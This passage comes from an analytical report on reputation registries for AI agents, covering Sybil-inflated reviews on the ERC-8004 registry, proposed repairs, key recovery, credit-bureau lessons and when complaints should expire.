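Ethereum's pre-launch specification warned that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputation of fake agents. In it, the designers described the standard's contribution as making feedback public in a common format, and they expected other developers to build systems that would rate the reviewers. In the live version, the summary function calculates an average only after the reader supplies a list of reviewers to include. Singh adds that people discussing the proposal feared a single official score would invite monopoly and gaming.

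This position has a lot of merit, because scores resist fake identities much better when they start from parties the client already trusts. The review of −155,000 harms only readers who include that reviewer in their list. Some services already filter reviews themselves. Quicknode (2026), which runs a site for browsing the registry, counts only reviews between 0 and 100 with tags on an approved list, so it would ignore the review of −155,000. It would still count 171 reviews of zero if they carried an approved tag.

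Xiong and colleagues reply that readers have too little to filter with. The expected systems for rating reviewers didn't yet exist, the tags had no agreed meaning, and any outside scoring service would have to start from the same doubtful reviews. Singh advises readers to rely on known clients or on reviews with proof of payment. But in Xiong and colleagues' data, only 772 of the 155,300 reviews cited a payment, and just 57 of those came from reviewers who weren't flagged. Even if every flag were a mistake, those 772 reviews could cover at most 772 of the 173,000 agents.

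### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard.

- Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail it from search results.
- Give every tag a unit, a range and a direction, and create one standard tag for an overall rating.
- Replace the plain average with a median or a similar measure, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. (One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.)
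- Require each review to cite a payment or task that others can verify, or at least show how many reviews do so.
- Make influence more expensive when more money depends on the score, for example with a stake that reviewers lose after a successful dispute.
- Group reviewers by their funder or verified identity, limit each group's influence, and extend the ban on self-rating to the owner's whole group.

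The live test and the defined tags would be fairly easy to add and would make the registry more readable, though they wouldn't stop anyone from cheating. A median works only with a reasonable number of honest reviews. If an agent has only one honest review, two fake ones are enough to control the median.

To verify proof of payment, Xiong and colleagues suggest checking that the money went to the agent's registered wallet before the client posted the review. But all but one of the payments they traced went to the escrow service, which pays agents at a different address. Nearly all the existing proofs would therefore fail the check, even if they were genuine. A principal could also pass it by paying its own agent, which is a weakness of payment-based ratings in general.

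Grouping reviewers by funder would stop the crudest attacks, but a careful attacker could fund each wallet through a different exchange account. Grouping them by verified identity would be more reliable, if someone issued the identities. Xiong and colleagues haven't tested any of these fixes against attackers who adapt, and they leave the effect on new agents for future research.

Other developers want to replace the open-ended number. *ERC-8259*, an early draft from a different author, would give each agent a score from 0 to 1,000. A blockchain program could let agents above 700 act freely, restrict those between 300 and 700, and reject those below 300. The author prefers to defend against Sybils by combining stakes with checks by trusted issuers. A developer of a competing rating service objected that a score of 400 based on one observation means something different from a score of 400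 based on 200 observations, and proposed publishing a level of confidence with each score. This is sensible for a registry where most agents have no reviews, because readers could tell an unknown agent from a bad one.

None of the stricter review rules seems to be in force on the live registry yet. According to Singh, in September 2026 any address except those of the owner and operators could still rate an agent, and proof of payment was optional.

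### The missing count of whitewashers

Xiong and colleagues don't estimate how often principals abandon a bad record and register again, and they probably couldn't have done so from this data. Gatta and colleagues distinguish between a "protocol identity" and an "economic identity", and note that ERC-8004 provides only the first. Agents 5,000 and 9,000 have separate entries in the registry, but there is no record of whether the same person profits from both.

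If the thief dropped one agent and registered another from a new wallet, an observer would see one agent become inactive and another appear. Thousands of agents become inactive for innocent reasons. On Base, the most active of the three chains by this measure, only 3.1 per cent of agents had an owner who updated them or replied to a review more than a day after registration.

Researchers could trace owners' funding, as Xiong and colleagues did for reviewers, and look for new agents funded from the same source as a badly rated one. GAO searched for chameleon trucking firms in a similar way, but it could also check whether the old firm had a crash or a fine to hide. In the registry, a terrible score may come from a competitor who spent a quarter of a cent. Many honest owners also register several agents from the same wallet.

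Whitewashing may well be rare at present because agents have little reason to do it. About 80 per cent of the registered agents had no reviews, and a bad score matters only if clients act on it. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone had chosen an agent because of its score, or lost money by doing so.

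## Who keeps the register, and what happens when it fails

A register that few clients use can do little harm, however bad its data is. If marketplaces came to depend on one, the bookkeeping agent could lose its work on all of them at once because of a stolen key or a false complaint. Who keeps the records determines how far such a failure spreads and whether anyone can undo it.

### Four ways to keep the records

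A single company or agency could run a central register that every marketplace consults. Competing bureaus could instead each collect reports from marketplaces and sell the resulting files, as credit bureaus do with people's debts. On a public blockchain, many computers would hold the same record, and nobody could edit it without being noticed. Marketplaces could also keep separate ratings but warn one another about serious events, such as a confirmed theft or a stolen key.

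| Failure | Central register | Competing bureaus | Public blockchain | Separate records, shared warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | No marketplace can check any agent | Marketplaces can ask another bureau, whose file may differ | Unlikely, though websites that display the record can fail | Affects one marketplace |
| Stolen key | One cancellation protects everyone | The owner has to convince each bureau | The thief may keep the identity unless the owner arranged a way to recover it | A warning can freeze the key elsewhere |
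| False report | Visible everywhere, but correctable in one place | Needs correcting in every file | Permanent, though others can reply to it or ignore it | Stays local unless it becomes a warning |
| Wrongful exclusion | Shuts the agent out of the whole market | Another bureau may have a clean file | Nobody can delete the agent, but popular scoring services can hide it | Spreads if other marketplaces copy the ban |
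| Abusive operator | Can sell, alter or withhold any record | Faces rivals, but they compete for marketplaces' business | Power moves to scoring services and anyone who can change the program | Can send false warnings about agents that leave |

A central operator can correct mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues note that it can store records for years, audit them and protect them from outsiders. Distributed systems are easier to manipulate and harder to build and test. But if a hacker or a dishonest employee gains control of a central system, the damage is greater than if many participants shared the work. Zhang and colleagues also warn that central registries may become bottlenecks in networks where agents work across many fields.

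During an outage, each marketplace has to decide what to do with agents it can't check. If it lets them all in, banned thieves can return, which gives them a reason to cause an outage. If it refuses them all, honest agents lose work. A reasonable compromise is to use that morning's copy of the register and block large advances until the outage ends.

Separate records for each marketplace limit the damage best, but an honest agent then can't take its good record with it when it moves. Sharing warnings can also make one complaint look like several. If marketplace B bans an agent because marketplace A did, marketplace C sees two bans that both rest on one complaint. Each warning should therefore name the investigator and include the findings. An established marketplace could also try to keep agents by threatening to send a warning about any that leave.

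### What happened with credit bureaus

Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold files on most American adults, who can't opt out, and sell those files to lenders, landlords and employers.

In a 2012 study, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) helped 1,001 people check 2,968 of their credit reports. One in four found an error that might affect their score, and one in five disputed an error and got a bureau to correct it. Only about one person in 20 had a score change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100. The FTC concluded that 5 per cent of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for things like car loans and insurance.

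Some errors come from confusing one person with another. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), an advocacy group, lists debts belonging to somebody else, debts that identity thieves ran up, and living people marked as dead. Agents that share a model, a hosting company or a payment address could be even easier to mix up.

US law requires a bureau to investigate when someone disputes an entry. According to ProPublica (2026), TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes about 38 million entries in 2021. If they had examined every entry themselves, they would have had about half a minute for each.

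Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees credit bureaus, found that Equifax had ignored evidence from consumers and relied too heavily on the companies that had supplied the disputed information. Equifax had also put deleted errors back into files, and faulty software had produced wrong scores for several hundred thousand people. The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million, which is less than $2 for each dispute it handles in a year.

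Many people eventually give up. The FTC later surveyed 121 participants from its 2012 study who still had an unresolved dispute. Of these, 84 still thought their file was wrong, and half of those 84 planned to drop the matter. (The other 37 had come to accept the disputed entries as correct.)

Competition between credit bureaus doesn't necessarily help, because their paying customers are mostly lenders, and a person may have to correct the same error at all three. ProPublica describes a Texan who complained to all three bureaus about a fraudulent account. Equifax provided relief, but TransUnion and Experian did not. Portable records for agents would have the same weakness whenever marketplaces keep their own copies. If a correction has a 90 per cent chance of reaching each of five marketplaces, independently of the others, the chance that it reaches all five is 59 per cent.

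Outside pressure seems to matter more. Experian resolved nearly 20 per cent of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 and less than 1 per cent in 2025, after the Trump administration sharply cut back the CFPB's work. TransUnion's rate roughly halved, while that of Equifax, which was under a CFPB order, held up. The comparison is imperfect. The CFPB says companies had been using different definitions of relief, and that the three bureaus together reported granting it in 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before.

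Complaints to the CFPB about credit reporting also rose, from just over 150,000 in 2019 to about 5.8 million in 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). The CFPB partly blames firms that dispute accurate entries for a fee, and AI tools that file complaints on people's behalf. It now requires people who open an online account to verify an email address and a phone number. A register for agents would have this problem from the start, since any agent with a bad record could appeal against every entry at almost no cost. A small deposit, returned unless the appeal is plainly baseless, would discourage this.

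Complainants and bureaus often disagree about whether an earlier dispute took place. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90 per cent of complainants said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau. Equifax confirmed this in about 37 per cent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 per cent, while Experian's figure matched or exceeded what consumers reported. An agent register could easily avoid such disagreements by giving a signed, dated receipt for every appeal.

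### How quickly to believe a complaint

Hoffman and colleagues describe a trade-off in how strongly a score should react to bad reports. The more strongly it reacts, the sooner it stops a cheat, but the more easily a few liars can ruin an honest trader. If a marketplace suspends the bookkeeping agent after one complaint, a rival needs only one fake client to remove it. Waiting for five complaints makes this harder but gives a thief time to rob four more clients.

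A register could avoid slander by recording only praise, but then nobody would be warned about job 201. It also can't rely on the word of the more reputable party, because cheats may slander the clients who complain about them to make those complaints count for less, as Hoffman and colleagues note.

The marketplace's response can instead depend on how much it knows. After a single complaint with proof of payment, it could stop the agent from taking new advances for a few days without changing its score. It would add the complaint to the shared record only after hearing from both sides. An honest agent would lose a few days of large jobs, and a thief could rob few others in the meantime.

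### Replacing, cancelling and recovering keys

A careful principal changes keys from time to time, since an old key may have leaked. In *key rotation*, the principal uses the current key to sign a statement naming its replacement, and the register moves the agent's history to the new key. But a thief who has copied the current key can rotate first and lock the principal out. To prevent this, the principal can register a digital fingerprint of the next key in advance and keep that key offline, so that a thief would need both keys to rotate.

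*Revocation* cancels a key, so that relying parties reject anything it signs from then on. It protects only those who check the key's latest status, and a dishonest principal can abuse it. After the theft in job 201, the principal could claim that a hacker had stolen the key a day earlier and was responsible. The signatures don't show whether this is true. One solution is to hold the principal and its stake responsible for everything the key does until the principal reports it stolen. This is harsh on real victims, but it gives principals a strong reason to guard their keys and report thefts promptly.

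*Recovery* is for owners who no longer control any valid key. They have to prove who they are in another way, such as with a passport, a backup code or the word of people they named in advance. An impostor might steal, forge or buy any such proof.

Suppose a register gets 1,000 recovery requests a year, 900 from real owners and 100 from impostors. A lenient check rejects 90 of the impostors and 45 of the owners. A strict one rejects 99 of the impostors and 270 of the owners.

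| Check | Identities given to impostors | Owners locked out |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 45 |
| Strict | 1 | 270 |

The strict check prevents nine thefts but makes 225 more owners start again. If each of them pays $1,000 in dues, the total cost is $225,000. An impostor who can use the identity on one marketplace might steal a $5,000 advance, so preventing nine thefts saves $45,000. In that case the lenient check is better. If the same record is accepted on five marketplaces, each impostor can steal $25,000, and nine thefts would also cost $225,000. Beyond five marketplaces, the strict check is better. Portability therefore makes recovery harder for honest owners, because it increases what a thief can take and so favors the strict check.

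Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, ran into a strict identity check when she disputed a debt on her credit report. ProPublica reports that her credit score fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. The loan's account manager confirmed that she didn't owe it. When she sent TransUnion another dispute by certified mail, the company replied by postcard that it didn't believe the request had come from her.

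The bureaus have reason to worry about impostors, partly because of their own failures. In March 2017 Equifax learned of a serious flaw in its software. According to the FTC (2019), Equifax's security team ordered staff to fix the flaw within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had. Hackers got in and found administrators' passwords stored as plain text. They took the names and birth dates of about 147 million people, and 145.5 million Social Security numbers. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million.

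Companies often use these details to check a customer's identity, so one bureau's breach made it easier for impostors to pass checks elsewhere. People can't replace a birth date the way they can a password. An agent register should therefore store recovery evidence separately from reputation records, and preferably keep no more of that evidence than it needs.

Delay also helps, because it gives a real owner a chance to object. The register could notify every contact address it has, wait two weeks, and block large advances until the recovery is complete. But if the owner is recovering from a theft, the thief holds the current key and can object too, so somebody has to judge between them. On a blockchain without an operator, the owner would have to name judges in advance, such as five business partners, any three of whom could approve a new key. A thief would then have to deceive or bribe three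 of them.

### When to forget

If a complaint never expires, a principal whose agent has one bad report may do best to discard the agent's identity. Deleting old complaints could reduce that incentive, although it seems to reward misconduct.

Suppose a bad report costs the bookkeeping agent $100 a month in lost work, and a new key costs $1,000 in dues. If the report expires after nine months, keeping the old key costs $900, so the principal keeps it. If the report lasts two years, keeping the key costs $2,400, so the principal buys a new one for $1,000. Extending the report from nine months to two years, or forever, therefore adds only $100 to the penalty. If the report expires after one month, the penalty is $100, and cutting corners is profitable more often. The best expiry period here is slightly under ten months, and a longer one deters more only if new keys also become more expensive.

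*Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2014) studies forgetting in a model where entrepreneurs can't change their names. They borrow money for one project after another. Safe entrepreneurs always succeed, while risky ones sometimes fail, though less often if they work hard. Lenders can't see who is risky or how hard anyone works. One failure proves that an entrepreneur is risky, and lenders then refuse further loans because someone with no reputation left to lose has too little reason to work hard.

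An entrepreneur whose failure is erased rejoins those with clean records, gets cheaper loans and again has a reputation to protect. But entrepreneurs also have less reason to avoid failure if they know it may be erased. In a numerical example, 5 per cent of entrepreneurs are safe, and hard work raises a risky one's chance of success from 33 to 43 per cent. Total welfare is highest if the bureau erases 63.5 per cent of failures. If safe entrepreneurs also fail 5 per cent of the time, the best share rises to 69 per cent. Erasing every failure is best only in rather extreme cases.

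In the model, forgetting never helps if hard work guarantees success, because failure then always results from misbehaviour. This suggests that a register should let complaints about late or poor work expire, since they may reflect bad luck, but keep records of proven thefts much longer. Keeping a theft on record helps only if a new key is costly.

Limiting good records has mixed effects in these models. Elul and Gottardi describe a model by Liu and Skrzypacz (2013) in which others can see only a player's recent conduct. Players work hard until their record is as good as possible, then exploit it and start again. In a model by Ekmekci (2011), a rating system with a limited number of grades and some randomness keeps players honest except at the highest grade. Vercammen (1995) found that forgetting can stop reputations from becoming so good that their owners no longer need to try. These results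 fit the earlier simulations in which recent-only histories exposed traitors sooner, but they also suggest watching top-rated agents closely.

### What happened when bankruptcies disappeared

More than 90 per cent of the 113 countries with credit bureaus in 2007 limited how long bureaus could report bad debts. US bureaus must remove a bankruptcy after ten years and most other bad marks after seven. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (Musto, 2004) used the ten-year rule to measure the value of the information in a bankruptcy record. The law fixes the removal date in advance, so a sudden change at that point is unlikely to come from a change in the person's circumstances.

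Among past bankrupts with fairly good credit scores, removing the bankruptcy from their records moved the average person's score past those of another 19 per cent of the population and raised their credit card limits by about $1,800. The score gain disappeared within a year. In the larger of two samples, people whose bankruptcies had been removed ended up with about $8,200 more debt than their earlier debts and scores predicted, and were more likely to be behind on payments. Musto concludes that removal led to excessive credit.

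Elul and Gottardi accept the evidence but not the conclusion, because extra lending can be worth some extra defaults. They cite Bos and Nakamura (2013), who studied what happened when Sweden shortened the time credit bureaus could report defaults. Lenders became stricter with people who had poor histories, and defaults rose, but total lending rose too.

The Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* examines how removing bankruptcies from credit records affects US car loans. Removal raised credit scores by 17 points and cut interest rates by about 0.23 percentage points. This was worth about $19 million a year to people with past bankruptcies and cost society about $598,000, or 3 cents for each dollar transferred. The dollar estimates are based on changes in interest rates and borrowing, so they probably leave out any effect on how many people go bankrupt.

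None of these borrowers could easily replace their identity, so the figures are weak evidence of how agents would respond. But they suggest that forgetting can do little harm when most of those forgiven are unlucky rather than dishonest.

Forgetting also has to be compulsory because, as Elul and Gottardi point out, no lender would choose to ignore useful information. Musto notes that the US rule applies to credit bureaus but apparently not to a lender's own files. Marketplaces could likewise keep private copies of expired complaints. A public blockchain can't erase anything, so old reports there could expire only if scoring services agreed to stop counting them.

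### Repair and appeal

Expiry doesn't compensate the client who suffered the loss. Elul and Gottardi mention an alternative called re-aging, in which a borrower who has defaulted later repays in full and the lender agrees not to report the default. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's mistake costs a client $300, and the report would normally last two years. If the principal pays the $300 and the register then cuts the report to six months, keeping the old key costs $900 in total, still less than a new key. The client gets the money back, and later clients can still see the agent's history.

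The register should mark such a report as settled instead of hiding it. Otherwise, a rich principal could pay to conceal one failure after another. Clients could also demand money from principals by threatening to file false complaints. Repair won't bring back a stolen advance, so the refund would have to come out of a stake.

An appeal is the right remedy for a false report, but a slow or hopeless one drives honest agents away too. If an appeal takes two months, the bookkeeping agent loses $200 of work while it waits. If the appeal fails, the principal can still abandon the key for $1,000, so appealing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 20 per cent. If a register upheld appeals as rarely as Experian granted relief in 2025, innocent principals would do better to discard their keys at once, and clients would find it even harder to tell them from cheats. Once-per-person identifiers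 would stop principals from starting again under a new identity, so a principal who wrongly lost an appeal would have to live with the false report until it expired.
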